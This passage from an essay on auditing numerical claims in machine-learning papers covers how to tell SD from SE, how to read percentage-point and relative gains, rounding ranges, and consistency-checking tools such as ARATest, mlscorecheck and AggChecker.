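Authors who average over several tasks can calculate the spread before or after averaging. *GlucoPRISM* (Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) tests models of blood-glucose readings on 14 combinations of task and patient group. Within a single combination, the SD over pretraining seeds was 1.56 points. When the authors first averaged the 14 results for each seed, the SD was 0.15 points. They report the smaller figure beside their averages because it describes how much those averages vary.

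That is the right choice, but the tenfold gap between 1.56 and 0.15 is probably exaggerated by luck. If the errors in the 14 combinations were independent, averaging would divide an SD of 1.56 by √14, giving about 0.42. The 0.15 came from three seeds. With six seeds, the SD was 0.53 and the mean rose from 68.01 to 68.44, an increase of nearly three times the original SD.

An SD calculated from a few runs is a rough estimate. For the invented log, a 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.76 to 3.63 points, assuming normally distributed scores.

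Pooling can also make the spread far too large. Tonoy and colleagues tested image classifiers on seven datasets with three seeds. For some summaries, they averaged each seed's results across the datasets and took the SD of the three averages. For others, their saved files contain the SD of all 21 results, and they warn that this SD includes differences between datasets.

Two correct calculations of the SD can give very different values from the same accuracies published by Tonoy and colleagues. In one configuration, the seven dataset means range from 40.5 to 96.2, while no dataset has an SD over seeds above 1.4 points. Pooling all 21 results would give an SD of about 19 points. Averaging across datasets for each seed and taking the SD of the three averages would give around 0.2 points if the seed affected each dataset independently. In another table, Tonoy and colleagues leave out the ± for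 averages because the spread would mostly reflect differences between datasets.

### What conferences ask authors to state

The NeurIPS checklist for authors has become more specific about error bars. According to Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, the organisers asked in 2023 whether authors had reported error bars, for example over random seeds. In 2024 they added that authors should state which factors of variability the bars capture. Recht criticises this "statistics creep", though he thinks it is worth checking whether a randomised algorithm gives stable results.

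According to the guidelines reproduced in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), authors should explain how they calculated an error bar and state whether it is the SD or the SE. They may report "1-sigma" bars if they label them as such. If they haven't verified that the errors are normal, they should preferably report a "2-sigma" bar rather than claim a 96% interval. But sigma can refer to either the SD or the SE. If it means the SE, a 2-sigma bar over five seeds equals the population SD, so readers can't tell the two apart from the number alone.

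Authors answer the NeurIPS checklist question about error bars in varying detail. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) specifies the mean ± 1.96 SEs across 20 independent runs, which is enough to repeat the calculation. *probly* (2026) says only that every figure and table comes with information about its error bars, so an auditor has to look there. Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of computation, according to a copy of the NeurIPS instructions titled *paper information checklist*.

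The equivalent form for computational linguistics, ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, asks whether a result is a single run, a maximum or a mean. It mentions error bars but doesn't ask whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error.

No one seems to have recently counted how many machine-learning papers define their error bars. Checklist answers are a poor substitute. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of such answers, lists one item for all summary statistics, including means, variances and error bars. A "yes" doesn't show that a reader could tell whether a paper's error bars are SDs or SEs.

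Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine published trials in a meta-analysis. If an analyst enters an SE where the formula needs an SD, an effect measured in SDs becomes √n times too large. In an average weighted by precision, the trial gets n times its proper weight. Anyone combining five-seed results from several machine-learning papers could make the same mistake, which would make the effect 2.2 times too large and the weight 5 times too large.

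### What an auditor can recover

An auditor with all five scores can calculate every measure in the first table and compare it with the claim. Without the scores, a reported significance test may help. Suppose a paper gives 72.0 ± 1.1 for the method and 64.0 ± 0.8 for the baseline, each over five seeds, and reports t = 11.3 for the difference. For two independent groups of equal size,

t = difference / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

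The auditor can convert the printed spreads to SEs under each reading and see which gives the reported t.

| Reading of the ± | Implied t |
|---|---|
| Sample SD | 13.2 |
| Population SD | 11.8 |
| SE | 5.9 |
| 95% half-width, normal | 11.5 |
| 95% half-width, t | 16.3 |

Rounding in the printed means and spreads can move these values by several percent, so 11.3 fits both the population SD and the normal half-width. The test rules out the other three readings but can't distinguish between these two. The auditor also has to know which test the authors used, because a paired test, which compares the method and the baseline seed by seed, gives t = 24.7 on the same log.

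A reported 95% interval can also be converted to an SE. If it comes from the normal distribution, the SE is its full width divided by 3.92. Dukre and colleagues report that their method beat an alternative by 0.63 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 1.35 and p = 0.079. Under a normal distribution, the SE would be 0.37 and p would be 0.086, which is too far from 0.079 for rounding to explain. They compared the methods on twelve pairs of source and target data, and a t distribution for twelve results gives an SE of 0.33 and p = 0.080, which fits. A t distribution for three results, one per seed, would give p = 0.064. The interval therefore probably describes variation between the twelve pairs. However, slightly different numbers of results would also fit, and a bootstrap interval need not follow any of these formulas.

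When a score is the share of questions answered correctly, the number of questions gives another check. If the share is p and there are N independent questions, the SE is about √(p(1 − p)/N). For Cheng's 53.80 on 500 problems, this is 2.23 points, close to the printed 2.24, so an auditor could have guessed without the caption that the bracketed number is an SE.

By the same formula, a single model that scored 72.0 on a test of 1,600 questions would have an SE of 1.1 points. If the paper gives neither the number of seeds nor the size of the test, the invented claim of 72.0 ± 1.1 could describe five training runs or one. Readers can count the runs in the log, but if there are five and the test has 1,600 questions, they would have to ask the authors or check the analysis code to learn which calculation was used.

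## Percentage points, relative gains and error reductions

A paper that reports 72.0 ± 1.1 for a method and 64.0 ± 0.8 for its baseline will often also report the improvement, and many readers remember only that number. The improvement depends on the seeds, checkpoints and averages behind both scores, and on a formula that the paper may not state.

### Four formulas for one gap

In the invented log, the final checkpoints average 72.0% for the method and 64.0% for the baseline. If a is the new score and b the baseline's, both in percent, authors could call any of these the improvement:

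| Improvement | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | a − b | 8.0 percentage points |
| Gain relative to the baseline | (a − b) / b | 12.5% |
| Gain relative to the new score | (a − b) / a | 11.1% |
| Cut in error | (a − b) / (100 − b) | 22.2% |

The 12.5% means that the method answers 12.5% more questions correctly than the baseline. The 11.1% takes the method as the reference, so it means that the baseline answers 11.1% fewer correctly. Authors may get this figure when they remove a component from the full method and report the drop. The 22.2% is the reduction in mistakes, from 36.0% of the questions with the baseline to 28.0% with the method (8.0/36.0).

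As baseline accuracy rises, a fixed difference in percentage points gives a smaller relative gain and a larger error reduction. An increase from 72.0% to 80.0% is 8.0 points, but the relative gain is 11.1% and the error reduction is 28.6%. The relative gain is larger than the error reduction whenever the baseline is below 50%, so authors who want an impressive number can pick the formula that gives the larger figure for their task.

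A researcher's blog post, *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, argues for reporting relative reductions in error, because a classifier with 90% accuracy makes half as many mistakes as one with 80%. The post concedes that this formula treats a drop from 80% error to 40% the same as a drop from 2% to 1%, though users would notice the first far more. It recommends reporting the original scores as well, which also lets an auditor check the formula.

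### What "improves by 8%" leaves open

If a paper says that a method "improves accuracy by 8%" over a baseline of 64.0, the new score could be 72.0 (8 points), 69.1 (8% more correct answers) or 66.9 (8% fewer mistakes). If the reader knows only that the new score is 72.0, the baseline could be 64.0, 66.7 or 69.6 under the same three interpretations.

People also confuse percentage points with percentages outside machine learning. In its advice to reporters, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes this as a common error. A rate that goes from 1% to 5% has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 400%, but not by 4%.

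*Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines several answers from a language model by comparing the reasoning behind them. The paper reports that one version of the method raised accuracy on a question-answering dataset by "13.53 %". Its table gives the scores as 48.91 and 62.44, so the gain is 13.53 percentage points, or 27.7% relative to the baseline. A reader who took the percent sign literally would expect a new score of 55.5. The slip does little harm because the table prints both scores. Later in the same section, the paper correctly uses "percentage points" for its average gains.

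An automated check can miss this kind of error. The matching rule of Alfaqeeh and colleagues would match "8.0%" to a logged 0.080 whether the value was a difference between accuracies or a relative change, and only the entry's label would show which it was.

It is hard to tell how common this confusion is. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a GPT-5-based checker to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes and found an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes. But the study sorts mistakes by where they occur (9.3% were in tables or figures), so it doesn't count how many were percentages that should have been percentage points.

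"Points" can also be ambiguous when the score is not a percentage. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements on benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. Sixty used a scale that could be converted to a common range of 0 to 5, 53 were win rates, and 44 used scales that could not be converted, such as totals with no stated maximum. A gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, becomes 0.11 on the common range. Relative changes also depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 8.0 to 8.2 on MT-Bench is 2.5%, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 9, the rise would be from 7.0 to 7.2, or 2.9%.

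### Unequal treatment of the method and the baseline

If the authors compare the method's best seed at its best test checkpoint (74.8) with the baseline's mean (64.0), the improvement grows from 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points. An improvement of 10.8 points is a 16.9% gain relative to the baseline, or a 30.0% reduction in error. Of the extra 2.8 points, 1.6 come from picking the best seed and 1.2 from picking that seed's best checkpoint.

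Both 74.8 and 64.0 match the log, so each score would pass a check on its own. The auditor has to identify the convention behind each score and determine whether the two scores use the same one. The invented log has only final checkpoints for the baseline, so it can't support a fair comparison between best checkpoints, and that missing data is itself a reason to question the 10.8-point difference.

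Unequal treatment can also start before training. In multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks together, *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes two ways of evaluating methods on the same datasets. Several papers from 2018 to 2022 trained for a fixed 200 epochs without tuning the learning rate, and reported the average of the last ten test epochs. The 2024 paper tunes the settings and reports the mean over five seeds. Anyone who compared a baseline copied from the older papers with a tuned result would credit the new method with the effect of the tuning.

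Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem with baseline scores when they examined seven popular papers that use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models. In most of them, the reported score of the model before this training was well below the official figure, which left the size of the improvement unclear. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly evaluated original model. Better prompts, sampling settings or answer parsing could have produced the same gains without any training. An auditor might find every one of these baselines in the logs without any sign that they were too low.

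### Averages of ratios

With several tasks, authors also choose whether to average the scores or the relative gains. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 20 to 30 on one task and from 80 to 84 on another. The relative gains are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%. If the scores are averaged first, accuracy rises from 50 to 57, a relative gain of 14%.

The two results differ because they weight the tasks differently. The gain on the averaged scores can be rewritten as

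Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) / Σbᵢ = Σ wᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ) / bᵢ, where wᵢ = bᵢ / Σbᵢ

The relative gain in the mean score weights each task's relative gain by its baseline score, which here gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. Averaging the two relative gains instead weights both tasks equally, so a task with a very low baseline can dominate the result. Relative error reduction reverses the order of the two tasks, since errors fall by 12.5% on the first (from 80 to 70) and by 20% on the second (from 20 to 16).

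*Prompt2Skill* (2026), on optimising language models' skills from written instructions, reports average gains of 36.1% and 83.0% over two alternatives. An appendix defines each average as an equally weighted mean of relative changes over 19 pairs of model and benchmark. It notes that these are neither percentage-point gains nor relative changes in a pooled accuracy, and that a pair with a small baseline can contribute a large change. Averaging the per-model figures in the main table could still give something other than 36.1%, because each is already an average over that model's benchmarks, and one model has three benchmarks while the others have four.

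The blog post on relative performance has no such formula. It reports average errors over 14 datasets of 0.171 for the best model and 0.266 for the baseline. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.643, but the post reports 0.571 as the error relative to the baseline. The 0.571 is most likely the average of the 14 per-dataset ratios, but an auditor would need the 14 pairs of scores to confirm this.

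In multi-task learning, the mean of ratios is a standard measure, written Δm. *TabPFN-MT* (2026) defines it for T tasks as

Δm = (1/T) × Σ (Mₘ,ᵢ − M_b,ᵢ) / M_b,ᵢ

where Mₘ,ᵢ is the multi-task model's score on task i and M_b,ᵢ is the score of a baseline trained for a single task. The 2024 paper on loss weighting points out that Δm rewards methods that concentrate on tasks that are easy to improve in relative terms. It still uses Δm as its main criterion because the field does.

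Averaging ratios can give contradictory results. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) gives an example in which a modified computer system is on average 2.6 times faster than the original, but 2.6 times slower if the ratios are inverted before averaging. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n ratios, avoids this and shows that the two systems are equally fast. For the two tasks above, it gives √(1.50 × 1.05) = 1.255, a gain of 25.5%, which is a third candidate value alongside 27.5% and 14%.

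The geometric mean also ranks methods in the same order whatever the baseline. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) warns that the choice of baseline can change the ranking under the arithmetic mean. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses the geometric mean for this reason, but first limits each relative error to between 0.01 and 100. An auditor who skips that step could get a different result if a model did extremely well or badly on one task.

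### How rounding spreads

An auditor who has only the printed scores, 72.0 and 64.0, knows each to within ±0.05 and their difference only to within ±0.1. The difference could be as small as 71.95 − 64.05 = 7.9 or as large as 72.05 − 63.95 = 8.1.

For the relative gain, the extremes are 71.95 / 64.05 − 1 = 12.3% and 72.05 / 63.95 − 1 = 12.7%. More generally, if each score is known to ±h, the relative gain is known to about

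± (h / b) × (1 + a / b)

The uncertainty grows as the baseline shrinks. For the task that went from 20 to 30, if scores are printed to one decimal, the 50% gain could be anywhere from 49.4% to 50.6%. The next table gives the ranges for the invented log.

| Improvement | Scores printed as 72.0 and 64.0 | Scores printed as 72 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, points | 7.9 to 8.1 | 7.0 to 9.0 |
| Relative to the baseline | 12.3% to 12.7% | 10.9% to 14.2% |
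| Relative to the new score | 11.0% to 11.2% | 9.8% to 12.4% |
| Cut in error | 22.0% to 22.5% | 19.7% to 24.7% |

With whole numbers, the ranges for the two relative gains overlap, so a printed "12%" fits both.

When authors calculate a difference from unrounded scores, it may not match the rounded scores they print. If the true means were 72.04 and 63.96, authors would correctly report 72.0, 64.0 and a difference of 8.1. Calculating from rounded scores can instead produce a result with more decimals than those scores support. Bianchi and colleagues report that the average number of mistakes per paper at one conference rose from 3.8 to 5.9, a "55.3% increase". The two rounded averages give that figure, but the unrounded averages could give anything from 51.9% to 58.7%.

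An auditor needs the unrounded logs when the values allowed by the printed scores fall partly inside and partly outside the range that rounds to the claimed figure. A claimed gain of "8 points" covers 7.5 to 8.5. The scores allow only 7.9 to 8.1, so the printed table is enough to confirm the claim. A claimed relative gain of 13.0% covers 12.95% to 13.05%, which lies outside the allowed 12.3% to 12.7%, so the table is enough to reject it under that formula. A claimed 12.5% covers only 12.45% to 12.55%, which is just part of the allowed range, so the auditor needs the unrounded values to confirm or reject it.

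The log itself must be precise enough. If the test set has 1,000 questions, a logged 0.712 means exactly 712 correct answers. With most other test sizes, a log that keeps three decimals rounds each score by up to 0.05 percentage points, as much as the printed table does. The auditor would then need the number of correct answers or the saved predictions.

A loose fixed tolerance is a poor substitute for these ranges. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), on automatically written statistical reports, uses a checker that accepts a number within 0.001 or 5% of a supporting value. On the invented log, a 5% tolerance would let a claim of 72.0 match all fifteen of the method's scores. The checker does sensibly limit the number of possible comparisons by accepting only listed derived quantities and rejecting ratios between arbitrary pairs of numbers.

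### ARATest

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a program that applies this reasoning about ranges to claims in papers. It adapts property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that must always hold (for example, reversing a list twice restores it) and software tests the rule on many cases. In ARATest, the rule comes from a claim and the cases usually come from the paper's tables.

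Someone first has to write a declaration, a short file with fixed fields. One field selects a relation from a catalogue, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset" or "the ratio of A to B rounds to the stated value". Other fields identify the quantities to compare, the cases the claim covers and the rounding policy. The declaration is typed, so the program rejects missing or invalid entries. It points to table cells without repeating their values, and fixed code does the arithmetic. An AI model may propose a declaration but never decides the verdict.

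Whether a claim passes can depend on which datasets it covers. In one paper, the claim names four datasets, and on those a new measure predicts accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary accuracy does. On a fifth dataset in the same table, ordinary accuracy is the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582 for the new measure. The claim excludes that dataset, so ARATest records the reversal as a boundary of the claim rather than a failure, whereas testing every row would have made the claim appear false.

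ARATest returns one of three verdicts. A claim about every case holds if all the cases pass and is violated if any case fails. It is inconclusive if no case fails but at least one can't be decided at the printed precision. When a claim is violated, the program saves the values that show the violation so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

He and colleagues tried the system on 243 claims from 33 research artifacts, which are structured records of a paper's claims, evidence and code. They obtained a faithful declaration with all its evidence for 54 claims. ARATest decided 40 of these, of which 32 held and eight were violated. In a version that already lacked two other components, removing the checks on magnitudes, such as ratios and means, cut the number of usable claims from 43 to 17.

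Seven of the 14 inconclusive claims could not be decided because the numbers were printed with too few digits. One paper claimed a gain of 21.8 points from scores of 79.1 and 57.3. The subtraction is right, but the rounded scores determine the gain only to within ±0.1, and checking the claim requires ±0.05. Such claims are correctly called inconclusive, though this may surprise authors whose arithmetic is right.

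Four of the eight violations arose when software converted the papers into artifacts. Two others were numerical errors that the papers' authors confirmed. One was in a paper that reported that its pruning method, APT, trained a model 8.4 times faster than a baseline. The training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1 give a ratio between 8.660 and 8.662, far outside the range of 8.35 to 8.45 that rounds to 8.4. The other error was in a paper by Knappe and colleagues, which listed one method's average gains as 3.14 and 0.97 points instead of the 2.44 and 0.91 in its table. The larger values belonged to the other method in the table. The corrected version has the right averages but still contains "13.53 %".

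He and colleagues also planted 553 faults in result tables from two papers and gave the same evidence to two language-model judges, one of which could use a calculator.

| | ARATest | Direct judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults detected | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
| Correct verdicts on distinct sets of evidence | 504 of 504 | 458 of 504 | 385 of 504 |
| False alarms on valid controls | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
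| Mean seconds per attempt | 1.66 | 15.11 | 16.81 |

The judges look worse in the first row than in the second because a detection counted only if the judge cited a comparison that the fault affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the direct judge had correctly rejected the claim on the basis of a different comparison. The calculator result is weak evidence about arithmetic, since the judge called the tool in only 44 of 504 first attempts, and 37 of those then hit an input limit.

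ARATest can also have an AI agent rerun released code to get fresh cases. In six such tests on two papers, four claims held and two were inconclusive. One claim required a mean rejection rate between 0.13 and 0.23. A single seed gave 0.235, but the mean over three seeds was 0.2075, so the claim held. If the declaration had not specified the mean, the test could have reported a false violation. Such tests were difficult to run at scale, and in a later campaign only seven of 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports.

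The evaluation's main limit is that He and colleagues tested the catalogue on the same 243 claims they used to design it, so coverage of new papers may well be lower. Most of the 189 claims left out need some other method, such as a proof. The planted faults came from only two papers, and 19 valid controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. AI reviewers, not people, checked the declarations.

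The perfect score on planted faults also depends on each declaration matching its claim. In a test with a smaller catalogue, an AI agent wrote 24 declarations and the reviewer accepted 18. In most of the rejected ones, the agent had changed the claim, for example by turning a rounded ratio into an inequality. Before ARATest could check "improves by 8%", someone would still have to decide whether it means percentage points, a relative gain or a reduction in error.

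## Working out which calculation the authors used

When several calculations match a printed number, an auditor has to choose between them using the paper's text, the authors' code and the other printed numbers. It is best to read the text and code before checking which calculations match. Someone who already knows that 73.3 is the mean at the checkpoints with the best test score will tend to read an ambiguous caption that way, and the caption then adds little evidence that the authors used that calculation.

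### What the authors wrote and ran

The table lists the usual evidence in a reasonable order, with the most informative first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Saved output with the printed value, the script and its settings | The calculation behind the cell | Someone may have regenerated it after the paper came out |
| Caption or footnote | What the authors claim for that table | Authors reuse captions from earlier drafts |
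| Method section | The paper's general rule | Some tables may be exceptions |
| Aggregation or plotting code | Calculations the authors could easily have run | The code may have changed or may offer several options |
| Names of log entries | What the training program recorded | "best_acc" may refer to validation or test data |
| The authors' other tables and papers | Their habits | Habits change between projects |

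If a caption conflicts with the method section, the caption is the better guide to its own table. If a caption conflicts with a saved output file, the auditor can accept both, because the file records the calculation and the caption only describes it. For example, if the file shows that a script averaged the best test scores but the caption reads "final checkpoint", the authors averaged the best scores and described the calculation wrongly.

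Some papers state which calculation they used. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether chemical reactions are feasible, gives three sets of scores for several models: one at a fixed budget of 20,000 training steps, one at the final step and one at the best checkpoint. It labels the first set as the reported one and calls the best-checkpoint set an optimistic upper bound. For one model, the averages are 74.6, 74.7 and 77.0. The authors probably chose the best checkpoint by its average and not by each score separately, because one of the four scores behind that model's average is 72.5 at the best checkpoint, lower than the reported 74.5.

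*A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2021) examined 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most of them didn't state which part of the image their scores covered.

Code is weaker evidence than the text because a script that gives the right number may not be the one the authors ran. Suppose the repository for the invented experiment has a script that gives 72.0 by default and 73.3 with an option called "best_test". The option makes the calculation easy to run, but the authors may have added it months later to answer a reviewer. The evidence would be much stronger if the version history showed that "best_test" was the default on the day they made the table, or if a results file from that day contained 73.3.

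Conversely, the current code may fail to reproduce a genuine result. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to recognise related versions of the skills that people write for AI agents. An appendix lists the data and the aggregation behind every AUC in the paper (the AUC is the probability that a related pair gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated one). The headline AUC of 0.974 comes from an original run, and nobody recorded how that run preprocessed the code in the skills. When the authors repeated the analysis with normalised code, the AUC was 0.931 or 0.926, depending on a random choice in the method. An auditor with only the newer scripts might wrongly conclude that the authors made up the 0.974.

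### Numbers that have to fit together

Authors usually produce a table with one script, so one reporting convention should explain all its numbers. In the invented log, 73.3 matches both the mean and the median of the five scores at the best test checkpoints. Suppose the paper prints 73.3 ± 1.2. The sample SD of those scores is 1.19, and none of the other usual measures of spread rounds to 1.2, so the result is most naturally read as their mean and sample SD.

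A printed 73.6 ± 1.3 also matches the log if the auditor checks each number separately. The best seed scored 73.6 at the final checkpoint, and the sample SD of the five final scores is 1.3. But the pair combines one seed's score with the spread around the five-seed mean, which is 72.0. A reader would take 73.6 for the mean and overestimate the method by 1.6 points.

It is therefore safer to match the central value and the spread together. The nine calculations on this log give seven different central values, and the five measures of spread give eight different values across its three rows. Matching the central value and the spread separately would accept all 56 combinations. If the central value must be a mean and the spread must come from the same five scores, only 13 remain.

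Neighbouring cells can help too. The baseline's final scores have a sample SD of 0.9 and a population SD of 0.8. If the table prints the baseline as 64.0 ± 0.9, that would support reading every ± in the table as a sample SD. If it prints 64.0 ± 0.8, either the authors treated the two rows differently or the reading of 73.3 ± 1.2 is wrong. A printed lead of 9.3 points would suggest they subtracted the baseline's final mean from the method's best test mean, which is an unequal comparison.

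### Testing published scores without a log

Kovács and Fazekas used the same kind of reasoning on papers whose logs they didn't have. Most of the papers in their retinal study used DRIVE, a public dataset with 20 test images. Each image shows a bright disk on a dark rectangle. The pixels outside the disk make up about 30% of the image, and any program can correctly label them as containing no vessels. Some researchers score only the disk, and others score the whole image.

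An invented example shows the effect. An image has 1,000 pixels, of which 700 are in the disk, and 80 of those 700 belong to vessels. A program finds 60 of the vessel pixels. It correctly leaves unmarked 600 of the other 620 pixels in the disk and all 300 pixels outside it.

| Score | Disk only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of vessel pixels found) | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Specificity (share of other pixels left unmarked) | 96.8% | 97.8% |
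| Accuracy | 94.3% | 96.0% |

Scoring the whole image raises accuracy by 1.7 points, although the program is the same. The scores also reveal which region the researchers used. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of vessel pixels, π:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Solving for π gives

π = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

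The disk-only scores imply that about 11% of the pixels are vessels, and the whole-image scores imply about 8%. An auditor can count the vessel pixels in the public images and see which share is right.

The published tests are stricter because they also require the number of correct answers to be whole. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) extended the method to any task with two classes. The user enters the numbers of positive and negative test examples, the printed scores and their numerical precision. The program tries every possible number of true positives (positive examples classified correctly) and calculates which numbers of true negatives would produce each printed score. The scores are possible if some whole number of true negatives fits all of them, but if no combination fits, either a score or the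 assumed procedure is wrong. The test covers 20 performance measures.

*mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes the open-source package for these tests, gives a case with 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The reported accuracy of 0.8464 and sensitivity of 0.81 fit 81 true positives and 850 true negatives. An accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, since 932 correct answers out of 1,100 give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482.

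In the retinal study, about 30% of the scores fitted neither region. Each of the others fitted only one of the two, so published rankings of these methods compared scores that weren't comparable. The tests catch fewer errors when a paper reports few scores or few decimals, so passing them is then only weak evidence that the authors used a particular calculation.

With cross-validation, researchers can calculate a score on each fold and average the results, or add up the counts from all folds and calculate the score once. Fazekas and Kovács recommend testing both if the paper doesn't specify. The simple test is enough for pooled counts. Averages over folds are harder because the program has to find whole numbers for every fold at once. It uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy linear conditions, but this works for only four of the measures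 (accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two). If the authors did not describe how they divided the data, the program also has to try every possible way of distributing the positive examples across the folds.

They applied this to a study that predicted premature birth from electrical signals from the uterus. The dataset has 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. The study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. None of the 918 ways of distributing the recordings among the folds can give these scores.

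The study mentions artificial positive examples, which brought the total to 244. The scores are possible if the researchers also tested on these examples. That would be a serious flaw, because the artificial examples closely resemble the real ones they were made from, some of which would have been in the training data. Other researchers had already reimplemented the methods of 11 papers, including this one, and concluded that they had this flaw.

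The distribution that Fazekas and Kovács found to fit is very uneven. One fold has a single positive among 102 recordings, and another has 100 among 101. This distribution shows that the scores are possible, but random assignment would almost never produce it. The formula for π gives better support. It is exact for pooled counts and should be close for averages over similar folds. Here it implies that 48.1% of the test examples were positive. The actual share of positives is 48.2% with the artificial examples and 12.7% without them.

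Scores that fail every standard test may still follow an unusual convention. Fazekas and Kovács looked at ten highly cited papers on skin lesions and could test seven. Two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that may be typing errors. In one of the other two, the authors had calculated each score twice, once with each class as the positive class, and taken a weighted average. This explained the inconsistencies, but it made their "sensitivity" the same as accuracy. In the last paper, some accuracies were higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Swapping columns and changing the classes didn't explain these scores.

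### A probability for each calculation

Elimination often leaves more than one calculation. An auditor can then use Bayes' rule to combine the match with the evidence from the text and code:

P(c | x) = P(c) × P(x | c) / Σ P(k) × P(x | k)

Here x is the printed number and c is one reporting convention. P(c) is the prior, or how plausible the convention seemed before the auditor looked for a match. P(x | c) is the probability of getting x under that convention. With a fixed log, it is 1 if the candidate value matches x and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all the rival explanations, k.

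The candidate explanations have to include "none of these", which covers typing errors, missing runs, results from another experiment, invented numbers and conventions that the auditor didn't think of. Without it, the probabilities of the matching conventions would always add up to 100%, however implausible those conventions were.

Suppose a paper prints 73.3 with no ±, and the auditor assigns prior probabilities of 0.10 to the mean at the best test checkpoints, 0.02 to the median, and 0.05 to "none of these". The mean and the median both give 73.3, while the conventions that share the other 0.83 give different values, so the printed number rules them out. The candidate values run from 72.0 to 74.8, a range that contains 29 numbers at one decimal place. If "none of these" is equally likely to produce any of them, its chance of giving 73.3 is 1/29.

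| Explanation | Prior | Chance of printing 73.3 | Product | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, best test checkpoints | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1000 | 82.2% |
| Median, best test checkpoints | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200 | 16.4% |
| None of these | 0.05 | 1/29 | 0.0017 | 1.4% |

Now suppose the caption reads "final checkpoint". The auditor should give the two matching conventions less weight, because the authors could have used either one only if they described their calculation wrongly. If the priors for these conventions fall tenfold, to 0.010 and 0.002, the probability of "none of these" rises to about 13%, even though the match is the same.

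All of these priors are assumed rather than measured, and the result can depend heavily on them. With a prior of 0.20 for "none of these", its posterior probability would be about 5% without the caption and 36% with it. An auditor should therefore write the priors down and try several. The even spread over 29 values is also an assumption, and it could be wrong because someone inventing a result might prefer a high one.

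A second reported number can help more than choosing the priors more carefully. Suppose the paper prints 73.3 ± 1.2, and half of authors using either matching convention would report the sample SD. The two products fall to 0.05 and 0.01. Under "none of these", both the mean and the spread now have to match. If the spread could be anything from 0.5 to 1.6, there are 29 × 12 = 348 possible pairs, and the probability of "none of these" falls to about 0.2%, or 2% with the contradictory caption.

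### Learning the priors from the rest of the document

Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, built a program that uses a similar rule and estimates the priors itself. The program, AggChecker, takes a database and a text about it, such as a newspaper article with its source data. It then looks for the database query that each number in the text summarises. A query selects some rows and applies a function to them, such as a count, a sum or an average. The program works in five steps:

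1. It breaks possible queries into fragments (functions, columns and conditions) and attaches keywords to each one.
2. For each number in the text, it collects the surrounding words. Words that are grammatically closer to the number get more weight. It also uses the previous sentence, the start of the paragraph and the headings.
3. It combines the fragments that fit these words into queries, runs the most promising ones and compares the results with the number. A typical article requires tens of thousands of queries.
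4. It ranks the queries by multiplying their prior, their fit with the words and a factor for the result. The factor is 0.999 if the result rounds to the number in the text and 0.001 if it doesn't.
5. It counts which functions, columns and conditions appear in the top-ranked queries for the whole document, uses these counts as new priors and repeats the process until they settle.

One article, on suspensions in American football, listed four lifetime bans, of which "one was for gambling". The database has five suspensions for gambling, only one of them indefinite. The word "lifetime" doesn't appear in the database, so the program can't find the right query from the wording alone. But 11 of the article's 13 claims depend on the length of the suspension, and the program learns this from the easier ones. An auditor does much the same when using a paper's clearly labelled tables to interpret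 an unlabelled one.

Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims from 53 articles. The table shows how often it found the right query.

| Information used | Right query ranked first | Right query in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 10.7% | 31.6% |
| Words and query results | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| Words, query results and learned priors | 58.4% | 68.4% |

The number in the text is the most useful clue to the calculation, which is a problem if that number is wrong. AggChecker found the right query less often for false claims, but it could still flag a claim when no likely query gave the stated number. About 12% of the claims were false. Without human help, the program detected 70.8% of these (about 34 of 48), but only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were false, with about 60 false alarms.

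Jo and colleagues intended people to make the final decision. In a trial, eight users checked claims about six times faster with AggChecker than by writing queries themselves. They also found all the errors in the articles they checked, but there were only three.

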